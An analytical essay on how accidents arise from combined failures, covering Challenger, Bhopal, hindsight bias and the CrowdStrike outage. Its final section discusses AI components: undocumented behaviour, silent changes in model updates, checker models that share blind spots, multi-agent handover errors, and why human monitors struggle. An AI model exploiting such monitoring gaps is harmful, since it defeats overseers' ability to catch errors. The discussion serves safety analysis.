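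When an operation has several defences, breaching one usually has no visible effect because the others still work. Whether one person's shortcut is dangerous therefore depends on which shortcuts other people have taken. Rasmussen's diagram of the *Herald of Free Enterprise* disaster shows decisions about the ship's design, the berths at two ports, cargo, passenger numbers and timetables. People in different departments made these decisions at different times, each trying to save time or money, and none of them could easily see how the decisions combined.

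Experience may not correct a dangerous shortcut, because the shortcut can go years without causing an accident. Suppose that leaving port before someone has checked the doors causes an accident once in 10,000 voyages, and that a ship makes 500 voyages a year. The chance of avoiding an accident is about 95 per cent over one year and about 61 per cent over ten. A crew that judged the shortcut by its results would probably conclude that it was safe, and would save time on every voyage.

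Rasmussen argues that Zeebrugge, Bhopal and Chernobyl came from this kind of migration and not from a coincidence of independent errors. His account fits Bhopal well because the plant was losing money and its owners had ordered cuts. It is less useful for prediction, because nearly every business faces pressure on costs and most do not have a disaster. Rasmussen recognizes that there is also pressure towards safety, such as from safety campaigns, but thinks it works only while it continues. He does not give a way to measure which pressure is stronger.

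The loss of the space shuttle Challenger is the best-known case of drift in engineering judgement. On 28 January 1986, hot gas escaped through a joint in one of the shuttle's booster rockets, and Challenger broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. Rubber O-rings should have sealed the joint. Engineers had found damaged rings after earlier flights, though the design did not allow for any damage.

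In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people at NASA and its contractor came to accept recurring damage on shuttle flights. She called the process the "normalization of deviance", which Downer summarises as the incremental acceptance of warning signals. Engineers examined the damage, judged that enough safety margin remained, and approved the next flight. The shuttle's safe return seemed to confirm their judgement. Similar damage on a later flight was then within their experience, and somewhat worse damage was only slightly beyond it.

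The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, gave an example of this reasoning. On one flight, gas had eroded a ring to a depth of one-third of its radius. An experiment had shown that a ring failed only when cut a full radius deep, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a sign of a fault and could not be used to measure safety.

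The safe flights were also weaker evidence than they appeared. Before Challenger's last launch, the shuttle programme had flown 24 times without a loss. By the 3/n rule, that record is compatible with a risk as high as one in eight per flight. The last launch also took place on a much colder morning than any before it, and cold makes rubber seals less able to close a gap. Like Ariane 4's record, the earlier flights provided little evidence about conditions they had not included.

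Each joint had a second O-ring as a backup. According to Leveson, tests many years before the accident had disproved the assumption that the two rings would fail independently, but nobody had recorded this in the database at the NASA centre where managers made the launch decision. In Vaughan's account, by contrast, people saw the warnings and reinterpreted them. Both problems could have contributed, but a better database would not have stopped engineers from treating known damage as normal.

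### Who could have known?

Barry Turner thought disasters were foreseeable in principle. According to Downer, Turner found that unheeded warnings had always preceded the disasters he studied, and he called these disasters "failures of foresight". The warnings were often scattered among people who had no occasion to combine them. One of his cases was a 1968 collision at Hixon, England, where a train hit a lorry carrying a huge transformer over an automatic level crossing. Eleven people died. The railway knew that the barriers gave only 24 seconds' notice of a train, and the haulage company knew how slowly its load moved.

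Kroll and colleagues argue that the hazards behind Chernobyl, Three Mile Island, Fukushima, Bhopal and Challenger were well known, and that social, political and economic factors kept people from acting on them. Their view suggests a different remedy from Turner's. His haulage company and railway needed to exchange information, but sharing information does not help much when people already have it and lack the authority or incentive to use it.

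Downer disagrees with both as general accounts. He argues that some accidents, which he calls "epistemic accidents", happen because engineers hold a belief that is reasonable at the time but turns out to be false. Every test depends on judgements about which conditions matter, and no finite set of tests can prove all those judgements right. Some will be wrong, and there may be no way to tell which before an accident. If so, engineers could do everything that anyone could fairly ask and still have an accident.

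Downer expects such accidents mainly in new technology, where engineers have little experience. He also expects them to recur until someone finds the cause, because every copy of the design depends on the same false belief. Metal fatigue destroyed two de Havilland Comet airliners within four months in 1954. The first wreck lay under water, and investigators learned only after the second crash that the square windows concentrated stress at their corners. By contrast, the exact combination of faults at Three Mile Island was unlikely to happen again, though Davis-Besse shows that parts of it could.

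It is hard to deny that epistemic accidents can happen, but this is little evidence of how common they are. Downer accepts that many accidents, perhaps most, are avoidable. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, he attributes the loss of a panel from an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in January 2024 to a simple, preventable error.

Even Aloha is a disputed example. US investigators criticised the airline's maintenance, and the industry already knew that some early 737s had imperfections that led to cracks. A passenger later said she had noticed a crack in the fuselage as she boarded. Downer answers that experts did not know what such cracks could mean, because they believed a crack would grow slowly and the straps would contain it. This is a convincing defence of the design, since the designers had good reasons for both beliefs, but a less convincing defence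 of the airline, which did not need a new theory of fatigue to look for cracks and repair them.

One way to compare the three views is to ask what someone would have had to do to discover the false assumption in time.

| Case | What it would have taken | View it best supports |
|---|---|---|
| Bhopal | Acting on an audit from two years earlier | Kroll and colleagues |
| Three Mile Island | Acting on memos about the same valve and the same mistake at Davis-Besse | Kroll and colleagues, though Perrow thought the memos stood out only in hindsight |
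| Challenger | Recording a test result where managers would see it, and treating seal damage as a defect | Turner on the test result, Kroll and colleagues on the damage |
| Fukushima | Asking what would happen if water got past the sea wall | Kroll and colleagues, in part |
| Ariane 5 | One ground simulation with the real unit and the planned trajectory | Turner |
| Aloha | Testing old, badly bonded fuselages in salty air for years, or suspecting that small cracks could suddenly join | Downer, in part |

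Kroll and colleagues' clearest case is Bhopal, where the audit listed most of the practices that led directly to the accident, including leaking valves and bad pressure gauges, but the company did not make sure that anyone corrected them. A similar accident at the plant had killed one person the year before. More information would have helped little, because the company was not using what it already had.

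Ariane 5 does not fit their claim, because the inquiry found nobody who knew that the new trajectory would stop the guidance units. It is also a poor example for Downer, because the belief that the units would keep working was easy to test. The project had the two facts it needed, the unchecked conversion and the faster build-up of velocity, but nobody connected them. Turner's account fits best, except that neither fact looked like a warning on its own.

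Much of the disagreement depends on what "known" means. Everyone on the Ariane project knew that a rocket without guidance would crash, and in that general sense nearly every hazard is known beforehand. People much less often know the particular way a failure could happen. Kroll and colleagues seem to use both senses, since they also write, following Perrow, that designers who had foreseen a failure would probably have redesigned the system. Their claim is strongest where people knew the particular mechanism, as at Bhopal.

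People also recognise a warning more easily once they know which accident followed, and accident reports rarely mention similar warnings that were not followed by an accident. Leveson notes that before the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA's shuttle programme was collecting 600 safety and performance measures a month, none of which helped to predict the accident.

In other cases people identify a hazard and then dismiss it as too unlikely. At Fukushima, the designers built the sea wall to withstand the events they thought likely, which Leveson considers reasonable as far as it went. But they did not design the plant to keep its power if water got past the wall, and a tsunami flooded the plant in 2011. The assumption that failed was an estimate of probability. Leveson cites a report on five crashes of large airliners and one near accident for which engineers had calculated a probability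 of one in a billion or less. In several of these cases, the calculation had persuaded them that the aircraft needed no specific protection against the event.

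## Are multiple causes a fact about accidents or about investigations?

Nearly everything we know about the accidents described so far comes from the people who investigated them. They reported several causes, perhaps because there were several. But an investigator who expected several causes, or who already knew the outcome, might have written much the same report about an accident that had only one.

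### How many causes does a flat battery have?

If every necessary condition counts as a cause, good outcomes have as many causes as bad ones, so having several causes does not distinguish accidents from normal operation. On an ordinary night, for example, the hospital ward keeps its power because the grid is working, the distribution board is intact and nobody has cut a cable.

Counting only faults and weaknesses keeps such background facts off the list, but the number of causes still depends partly on the investigator, who can divide a weakness as finely as she likes. One investigator might write "flat starter battery" where another writes "loose charger cable, no low-voltage alarm, and a monthly test that left out the charger". The second list has two more causes, although both describe the same accident. Investigators can also list defences that the hospital never had, such as a second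 generator or an agreement to move patients to a nearby clinic. Any of these might have saved the patient, and an investigator could think of more.

Faults are also common in places where nothing goes wrong. Suppose investigators find eight departures from procedure at a hospital that failed during a storm. If an inspector would have found eight on an ordinary day, the list is no evidence that all eight, or even two, were necessary for the failure. The investigators would have to compare the hospital with similar ones that got through the same storm. The sister ship's safe crossing with open bow doors was so informative in the Zeebrugge case because it allowed this kind of comparison.

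These objections are convincing against any argument that relies on the number of causes listed, but they don't refute the claim that conditions had to combine. Whether a charged starter battery would have kept the ward's power on depends on the equipment, not on how anyone words the report. A defender of the multiple-cause view should therefore say which changes would have altered the outcome.

### What investigators look for

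An investigator's model of how accidents happen shapes what she finds. Erik Hollnagel calls this "What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find", a phrase Reiman and Rollenhagen cite in a paper on biases in safety management. An investigator who uses the Swiss cheese model asks about each layer of defence and the managers behind it, so she will usually find several holes in the defences and a management decision. One who uses the domino model will find a sequence of events. An article from the Institution of Chemical Engineers (IChemE) points out that investigators rarely recognise the model behind their method.

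The article also argues that causal reasoning is no longer sufficient for modern process plants. That may be true if "causal reasoning" means tracing simple chains of cause and effect. But an investigator still needs some idea of what would have happened without a given fault to tell whether it contributed to the accident or was merely present.

Reiman and Rollenhagen write that major accidents have proved safety models wrong, but only until someone explained the accident in hindsight as fitting an existing model. If people can make almost any accident fit the Swiss cheese model or STAMP, then even a large number of accident reports written with those models does little to confirm them.

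The same habit can produce too few causes. *The Need to Understand Why Things Go Wrong*, a chapter on accident analysis, cites Nietzsche's remark in *Twilight of the Idols* that people settle for the first explanation that puts the unknown in familiar terms. McDonnell Douglas, for example, settled for blaming a baggage handler. So the bias favours whatever the investigator had in mind beforehand, whether that is one cause or many.

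One could measure the effect by giving several teams the same evidence and different methods. A factor that every team found would probably be part of the accident, while one that only a single method turned up might be a product of that method. The dispute over the air traffic failure of November 2026 only loosely resembles such a trial, because the four parties differed in evidence and interests as well as method.

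### Knowing how it ended

The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff (2003), in *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, a reprint of his 1975 paper, describes three experiments on how knowing an outcome affects people's judgement. In the first, students in Israel read a passage of about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as the war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Four other groups also read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as the true one. Each of these groups was given a different outcome, so three of them got a false report.

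Among the English-speaking students, in groups of 20, those who had no report put the probability of a British victory at 34 per cent on average, and those who read that the British had won put it at 57 per cent. Students who read that the Gurkhas had won put the probability of that outcome at 38 per cent, compared with 21 per cent among those who had no report. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across four events. In every one, people who read that an outcome had happened rated it more likely than those who had no report did, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

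In the second experiment he asked students who knew the outcome to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In the third, students had to guess the answers of others who did not know the outcome, and the gap was 8.7 points. Neither figure was significantly lower than the original 10.8.

In another part of the study, closer to what accident investigators do, the students rated the relevance of each fact in the passage on a seven-point scale. One fact was that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated it 5.8, compared with 4.1 from those who thought the Gurkhas had won and 4.3 from those given no report of the outcome. But the average rating over all twelve facts stayed between 4.5 and 5.0 in every group.

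If accident investigators are like these students, knowing the outcome changes which facts they consider important more than it changes how important the facts seem in total. Hindsight would then lead them to list the wrong factors without making the list much longer. The evidence is thin. The students rated sentences rather than investigating accidents, and in the third experiment those who knew the outcome gave more reasons for their answers than those who did not.

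The size of the bias is uncertain. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a database of replications, lists three attempts to repeat the study. One, with 890 participants, succeeded and found an average effect of 0.60 standard deviations. The other two failed. Seda et al. (2025), in *Hindsight Bias*, tested 431 people in Brazil and found no significant difference; the effect was only 0.12 when they pooled all the comparisons. The other failure, from 2024, also dealt with depressive symptoms and reported its result in nearly the same words, so the two may share their data.

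*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), a look back at the original paper, reports that later studies found the bias in many settings. Meuer et al. (2022) write that it occurs in individual judgement and in written accounts such as Wikipedia articles. According to the review, warning people about the bias doesn't help, but helping them reconstruct what they could see beforehand might.

Hindsight bias is a serious problem for claims that a disaster was foreseeable, but less of a problem for claims that a condition was necessary. An investigator may badly overestimate how obvious a flat battery was and still be right that a charged one would have kept the ventilators running. With software, people can often settle whether a condition was necessary by rerunning the same events without it.

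### Failures that people can run again

In *Simple Testing Can Prevent Most Critical Failures*, Yuan, Luo and colleagues (2014) studied 198 randomly chosen failures in five widely used systems that store or process data across many machines. Two people examined each failure separately before agreeing on an explanation, and the team reproduced 73 of them. The team also counted the minimum number of input events, such as starting a service or losing contact with a machine, needed to cause each failure.

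| Events needed | Share of the 198 failures |
|---|---|
| One | 23% |
| Two | 50% |
| Three | 17% |
| Four | 5% |
| More than four | 5% |

77 per cent of the failures needed more than one event, and 90 per cent needed no more than three. Where several events were necessary, their order usually mattered too. This result is not trivial, because one event was enough for nearly a quarter of the failures.

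But most of the events were ordinary work. In one case, a user stored a block of data, the user added to it, and a second machine later joined the system. The software was supposed to copy the block to the new machine, but it had kept an outdated version number for the block, so the first machine blocked the copy. That failure needed three events but only one flaw. The table therefore supports the idea that conditions combine, but it doesn't show that several things had to be wrong.

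Better evidence for Cook's view comes from the 48 failures that Yuan and colleagues called catastrophic because all or most users lost access or data. In 44 of them, an initial fault produced an error that need not have been serious, but the code meant to handle the error did so incorrectly. Only 25 per cent of the other 150 failures involved bad error handling. A second flaw, in the error-handling code that served as the last line of defence, most often distinguished the large failures from the small ones. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that their sample leaves out the many errors that such code handled correctly.

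They also found that simple tests of the error-handling code would have caught the underlying faults in 58 per cent of the catastrophic failures, though with only 48 cases the margin of error is about plus or minus 14 points. Some of the mistakes were basic. One error handler only wrote a line to a log, under a programmer's note reading "TODO", and it brought down a cluster of 4,000 machines. Several conditions had to combine before that code did any harm, but a single simple test would have found the fault.

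Yuan and colleagues then looked for the same mistakes in code that had not yet failed in this way. They wrote a program that applied three simple rules drawn from past failures and ran it on nine systems. Developers fixed or confirmed 143 of the bugs and bad practices it reported. This is a good answer to the charge of hindsight, because a pattern the team had only imagined in old failures would be unlikely to reveal so many real problems in other code.

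In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) instead counted how many conditions must hold at the same time to trigger a failure. If a microwave oven fails only when someone sets the power to "High" and the timer to 20 minutes, the count is two. They analysed 329 error reports from a large NASA data system and compared them with earlier studies. Of 109 medical device recalls with detailed enough records, all but three needed no more than two conditions, and none needed more than four. In a web browser and a web server, more than 70 per cent of failures needed one or two conditions, and none needed more than six. *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, a later summary from NIST, the US standards institute, reports the same pattern for other software.

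By this rule, many failures have a single trigger. Kuhn and colleagues put Ariane 5 in that group because its failure required only one operating condition, a horizontal velocity greater than that of earlier rockets. The inquiry into the same loss found an unnecessary alignment routine, an unprotected conversion and a rule that shut down working computers. Both descriptions are correct, because Kuhn and colleagues counted the conditions a tester would have had to set up, while the inquiry looked for what the designers could have changed.

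Kuhn and colleagues also found that failures in products under development took more conditions to trigger than failures in products already in use. This fits poorly with Cook's view, because if engineers keep removing faults that cause trouble by themselves, products already in use should fail mainly through rare combinations. The comparison is rough, since the medical devices were much smaller programs than NASA's system, but it doesn't support the idea that only complicated failures remain after years of use.

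### One bad file?

On 19 July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) lists six findings, although at first sight the accident had one cause, a bad file.

CrowdStrike's software watches for signs of an attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where one error can stop the whole machine. The company regularly sends the software small files of rules that describe suspicious behaviour. In February 2024 CrowdStrike introduced a new type of rule whose definition listed 21 input fields, but the software supplied only 20 values.

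For months this did no harm. Every test, and the first several sets of rules that customers received, had a wildcard in field 21, which accepted any value, so the program never had to read it. On 19 July a new rule required a specific value in that field. The program tried to read a twenty-first value from a list of 20, and the computer crashed. Ten days later, about 99 per cent of the usual number of Windows machines were connected to the company again.

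The new rule in the file used field 21, which the definition allowed. A program called the validator had checked the file against the definition and passed it.

The next table takes the company's remedies one at a time. The middle column is an inference from CrowdStrike's explanation.

| Remedy | Would it have prevented the crash by itself? | What else it protects against |
|---|---|---|
| Supply the missing value | Yes | Very little |
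| Compare the number of fields with the number of values when building the program | Yes, in February | The same mismatch in other types of rule |
| Check the length of the list before reading from it | Yes | Any similar rule that asks for a value that is not there |
| Test every field with something other than a wildcard | Almost certainly | Other faults that wildcards hide |
| Make the validator check rules against the values actually supplied | Yes | Later rules that ask for too many values |
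| Run each new rule in the real program before release | Almost certainly | Many kinds of faulty rule |
| Release new rules in stages | No, but far fewer machines would have crashed | Almost any faulty rule, provided the first machines reveal the fault |

Any one of six fixes available to the company would have prevented the accident. When several conditions are each necessary for an accident, as with the hospital's two sets of batteries, fixing any one of them is enough to prevent it. So the fact that one fix would have been enough doesn't show that the accident had only one cause.

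The flaws also did no damage on their own. The mismatch had been on customers' machines for about five months, and a missing length check does no harm as long as every rule reads only values that exist. This is a clearer case of Cook's pattern than the Microsoft outage, where one flaw may have been enough to interrupt the service.

A sceptic could answer that CrowdStrike made one mistake, the mismatch, and that the other items on the list are safeguards that might have caught it. The sceptic is partly right. The validator relied on the definition, and the tests left field 21 open, so neither could reveal that the program and its definition disagreed. Listing them as separate failures makes the accident look more complicated than it was. But the missing length check was a separate flaw, because programmers routinely include such a check to guard against this sort of mistake.

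A fair count might be two flaws in the code and one blind spot that the checks shared. CrowdStrike's summary also lists three issues, grouped a little differently. Its findings number six, and news of a bad file suggests one cause. The answers in the middle column of the table stay the same even though the count depends on who is counting.

CrowdStrike wrote the analysis of its own failure, and a company in that position may prefer to blame a "confluence" of issues rather than a single blunder. The technical account is easy to believe, because the fault is simple and a crashed machine leaves a record of what it was doing. The analysis is weaker on the company's decisions. It recommends in one sentence that new rules go out in stages, but doesn't explain why the company had been sending them to everyone at once.

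### Which factors deserve attention?

A contributing factor is useful if removing it would probably have changed the outcome and it is specific enough for someone to remove. One example is "The tests used only wildcards in field 21." "Poor attention to quality" is too vague, because nobody would know what to do differently or how to check later whether they had done it.

Ranking the factors is harder, because the one that contributed most to the last accident may matter little for the next. CrowdStrike's most direct repair, supplying the missing value, does almost nothing about other faults. A better approach is to estimate how much future loss each change would prevent and compare that with what the change would cost.

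Suppose a software company expects four faulty updates over the next ten years, each of which would crash every customer's machine. One would come from reading past the end of a list, and three from other faults. A length check would prevent one outage and leave three. Staged release would prevent none of the faults, but if the first stage reached 1 per cent of machines and always revealed the problem, the four updates together would do only 4 per cent of the harm of one full outage. Let p be the share of faults that the first stage reveals. The expected harm, in full outages, is

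4(1 − p) + 4p × 0.01.

This falls below three when p is more than about one quarter. Staged release could therefore be the best investment on the list, even though it is the only remedy that would not have prevented the 19 July crash. If both changes are cheap, the company should make both.

Lundberg et al. (2010), in *What you find is not always what you fix*, describe an ideal in which investigators identify causes and then propose remedies for them, but note that earlier research found cognitive and political biases that lead investigators away from it. Some departures are sensible, since a remedy may cost too much or create a new danger. A report can list every factor the investigators accepted and explain why they proposed no remedy for some of them, so that readers can tell whether a cause was too expensive to remove or people were reluctant to mention it.

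### When may an investigation stop?

Investigators can always ask what led to a cause they have found, so they have to stop somewhere. For example, CrowdStrike's tests left field 21 open because someone chose the test data by hand. An investigator could then ask who chose it, what they knew about the program, who trained them and who set the deadline.

Investigators can reasonably drop a line of questions when no likely answer would change what anyone should do. For CrowdStrike, learning who chose the wildcards probably adds nothing once every field has a proper test. Learning why the company released rules to everyone at once might add a great deal, because if the cause was pressure to respond quickly to new attacks, the same pressure could weaken the new staged rollout.

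Sometimes investigators run out of evidence first, and they should then record a gap rather than a cause. By early December 2026 the FAA had been unable to interview the technician at El Dorado, so its account could go no further than "he forced it through", though there was plainly more to learn. Norway's accident investigation board, the AIBN, requires investigators to base their analysis on facts and lets them return to an earlier phase when they find something new. Any stopping point is therefore provisional, which suits a case where the logs and the main witness may still become available.

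### Responsibility without a scapegoat

In his guide to human error, Sidney Dekker (2017) contrasts an old view that treats a mistake as the conclusion of an investigation with a newer one that treats it as the starting point, from which investigators ask how the mistake was connected to the person's tools, tasks and surroundings. He applies the newer view to managers and regulators as well, since a finding of "managerial deficiencies" can stop an investigation too early, just as "pilot error" can.

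This approach need not excuse everyone, even if there is always something further back to blame, as long as investigators keep explanation and responsibility apart. They explain an accident by asking what would have changed the outcome, and judge a person by asking what that person knew, what they had the power to do, and what their job required of them. The pilot who typed R on the approach to Cali contributed to the crash, but his chart gave R as the correct letter. The managers at McDonnell Douglas were further from the crash near Paris, but their responsibility is much heavier because they had design recommendations from federal investigators, and the authority to act on them, almost two years before it happened.

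Hindsight makes such judgements too harsh, and since warning people about it has no visible effect, telling a disciplinary panel to be fair will probably not help. Fischhoff's design suggests a better method. An investigator could give several qualified people the information that the person had at the time, leave out what happened next, and ask each what they would do. For El Dorado, they would read about an unstable connection, an earlier failed attempt and whatever instructions the technician had, but not about the grounded flights. If nearly all of them would stop and call for help, there is a case for holding the technician responsible, though the FAA would still need to explain how one technician could disrupt air traffic across the country. If most would carry on, replacing him would not make the next installation any safer.

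## Why does a well-tested AI model not make the operation around it safe?

Suppose the hospital whose backup batteries failed now uses a language model, a program trained on large amounts of text, to read its technicians' maintenance reports. The model marks each report "urgent", "routine" or "closed", and an ordinary scheduling program books the repairs. The model and the software that calls it form an AI component, one part of a larger operation. In a test on 500 old reports, the model's marks matched those of experienced engineers 98 per cent of the time.

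That is a good result, but it doesn't show that the ward will keep its power in the next storm. As with any component, the harm depends on which reports the model gets wrong and how the rest of the hospital handles them. AI components also make several familiar problems harder to manage.

### Unwritten dependencies

A relief valve comes with a specification that lists its opening pressure and the temperatures it can withstand. Engineers can go through the list and check which of these facts the plant relies on. The list may be incomplete, as it was for Ariane 5's guidance units, but it gives them a starting point. A trained model has no complete list of this kind. Its developers choose examples and a measure of success, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers until its outputs score well. Kroll and colleagues describe AI systems as often specified "inductively rather than procedurally",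 meaning by examples instead of rules.

After a few weeks, the hospital's engineers notice that the model marks vague reports urgent. They find this useful because they can phone the technician and ask what he meant, and they stop looking for vague reports themselves. The ward's safety now depends on a behavior of the model that nobody asked for or wrote down. The test is only weak evidence that this behavior is reliable. If 30 of the 500 reports were vague and the model marked all 30 urgent, its error rate on vague reports could still be as high as one in ten by the 3/n rule.

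Kroll and colleagues argue that this does not make AI a special case. Large conventional programs also behave in surprising ways, and they think developers stopped writing proper requirements because they assumed machine learning was entirely new. They have a point, since the hospital could write a requirement that vague reports go to a person and then test for it, but a written requirement covers only the dependencies that somebody has noticed.

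### A new version behind the same interface

Some months later the supplier releases a better version of the model, which agrees with the engineers on 98.8 per cent of reports. Errors fall from 20 in every 1,000 reports to 12. Of the old version's 20 errors, 18 led to needless visits and two were missed faults. The new version causes only three needless visits but misses nine faults, because it tends to treat a vague report as a sign that nothing is wrong. Despite its higher score, it makes it more likely that nobody replaces a flat starter battery. The scheduling program can't detect the change, because it still receives one of the same three words.

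The supplier need not be involved. A manager might add a line to the prompt (the written instructions that accompany each report) asking the model to keep the urgent list short. Technicians might start dictating their reports, so the wording no longer resembles the test examples. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) applies Leveson's accident model to AI and lists model updates and changed operating conditions among the things that can make people's beliefs about an AI component outdated.

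Ordinary software updates can also change behaviour unexpectedly, as Microsoft's did in July 2026, but a programmer can compare the two versions line by line. Comparing the internal numbers of two AI models would not normally reveal that the new one closes vague reports. To discover that, the hospital would have to run both models on the same set of reports, with enough vague ones for the change to show.

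*MAESTRO* (2026), which presents a test suite for systems of several AI agents, found that faulty runs often finish without any error signal. It also found that different underlying models fail in characteristic ways, so replacing the model can change the kind of failure as well as the number.

### Checkers with the same blind spots

The obvious precaution is to have a second model check the first. Suppose the hospital gives a whole repair to an AI agent, an AI component that can take actions through tools. The job takes ten steps, from reading the report to ordering the part and booking a technician, and each step goes wrong 1 per cent of the time. If e is the chance of an error at each step, c the share of errors that the checker catches and n the number of steps, the chance that the whole run succeeds is

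(1 − e(1 − c))ⁿ.

| Checker | 10 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 37% |
| Catches 90% of errors | 99% | 90% |
| Catches 40% of errors | 94% | 55% |

With the weaker checker, nearly six runs in 100 fail instead of one. (The formula assumes that errors at different steps are independent and that the checker always corrects what it catches and never raises a false alarm.)

The hospital could easily mistake the weaker checker for the stronger one. Its engineers might plant mistakes in the agent's work, find that the checker catches 90 per cent of them, and put 0.9 into the formula. But the agent's own mistakes differ from the planted ones. If five-ninths of the agent's own mistakes fall in blind spots that the two models share, the checker will miss all of those and catch 90 per cent of the rest, which is 40 per cent of the total.

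There is good evidence that models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent for random choices. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them.

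Buying the checker from a different company helps only a little. In the 71-model set, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, after allowing for accuracy. Accuracy made a bigger difference. A model one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed with an average model about 5.5 points more often. Two highly accurate models are therefore likely to make few errors but share many of them, much as the separate programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment failed on the same difficult inputs.

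The 60 per cent covers only questions that both models got wrong, so the share of errors a checker misses can be lower. Suppose a model makes 100 errors and the checker is also wrong on 50 of those questions. At 60 per cent agreement, it will give the same wrong answer on 30, so it will catch 70 errors if it flags every answer that differs from its own. It would catch only 40 if it were wrong on all 100, so the last row of the table is the worst case for an average pair of models answering multiple-choice questions. These data don't show whether checking a long piece of work would turn out better or worse.

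Some of the agreement may come from errors in the official answers rather than in the models. If the official answer to a question is wrong, two good models will both give the right one, and the study will count this as a shared mistake. This would affect the most accurate models most. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different task, in which 20 models rated how well résumés matched job descriptions. But the objection partly applies there too, since an odd human rating would make all the models seem wrong together.

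*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) proposes to make AI systems reliable through redundancy and consensus among agents. As with N-version programming, voting will help less when the agents make the same errors, and unanimous agreement could make a shared error look more trustworthy.

### When agents pass work to one another

Developers often divide a job among several agents, so that one plans, another carries out the plan and a third checks the result. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) investigated why such teams often do little better than a single agent on standard tests. With expert annotators, they closely analysed 150 traces, which are records of what the agents wrote and did in each run, and identified 14 kinds of failure. The annotators' agreement was 0.88 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. The researchers then used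 a language model to apply the same labels to more than 1,600 traces from seven widely used frameworks for building such teams.

The 14 kinds fall into three categories. The descriptions below follow a summary in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), and the hospital examples are invented.

| Category | What goes wrong | At the hospital |
|---|---|---|
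| System design | Ambiguous instructions, unclear roles, missing constraints | No instruction says which agent confirms that a part has arrived |
| Misalignment between agents | Failed communication, conflicting aims, different versions of the facts | One agent orders a battery and writes "battery dealt with"; another takes this to mean that someone has fitted it, and closes the report |
| Verification | Weak or missing checks of the result | A third agent checks that the form is complete, not that the generator starts |

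In the battery example, replacing either agent with a flawless one would not change the outcome, because the first ordered the part as instructed and the second drew a natural conclusion from the message. The failure occurred in the handover between them, as it did between the leg sensors and landing software of the Mars Polar Lander.

Cemri and colleagues conclude that better models will not be enough, because even an organisation of capable individuals can fail badly if its structure is flawed. The traces came from models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3, which much stronger models have since replaced, so their conclusion was partly a forecast. A more capable agent might ask what "dealt with" means, but it would not be told that a third agent had also ordered a battery unless the system was designed to pass that on.

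Reviewing a few dozen failures will usually reveal the main types but not the rare ones. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) sorted 3,211 failed runs under 26 detailed labels. Random samples of 50 runs contained every broad category but only 81 per cent of the detailed labels, and samples of 500 contained 95 per cent. An agent misreading a tool's output was among the slowest failures to appear. The samples all came from one collection, so they don't show that another system would fail in the same ways. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* argues that nobody can tell from a system's design alone which of 14 kinds of failure it is most likely to suffer. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) derives a separate list of failures for each system from its own runs.

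Some researchers try to identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure. *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) describes several such methods, including training a model on runs that researchers replayed with changes. Replaying a run with changes applies the "without which" test to an accident that people can repeat. The method can still mislead if it identifies only one step, because changing either the first agent's message or the second agent's reading of it would have saved the battery order. Judgements made without a replay are less dependable. In MAESTRO's tests, models that assessed failures from the final answers sometimes gave different causes for the same failure.

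All these studies count tasks that agents got wrong, and most such failures harm nobody. The studies that examined only failed runs also can't show how often the same misunderstandings occur in successful ones. But they do support not dividing a job among agents without good reason. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer* cites a 2026 study by Xu and colleagues in which a single agent with the same tools and information often matched or beat a team at much lower cost.

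### A person in reserve

Many operations rely on a person to catch the AI component's mistakes. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this job is hard, using examples from chemical plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator, which usually means watching the machine and taking over when it fails.

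Skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring a process may control it like a beginner. Yet people usually have to take over when something is already wrong, which takes more skill than usual. They also lack a picture of what has been happening. Bainbridge notes that operators who ran plants by hand would sometimes arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

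Bainbridge cites experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot watch effectively for rare events for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor for these events, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't ensure that they pay attention, because people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Even an attentive operator may be unable to judge the machine's decisions. If a computer is used because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, the person cannot check its reasoning in real time. Bainbridge calls such checking "an impossible task". She adds that the most successful automation may need the greatest investment in training, because it gives operators the least practice. For example, if an engineer at the hospital reviews 200 of the model's marks a day and one in 1,000 is wrong, he will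 see an error about once a week. With a better model that is wrong once in 10,000, he will see one about every ten weeks.

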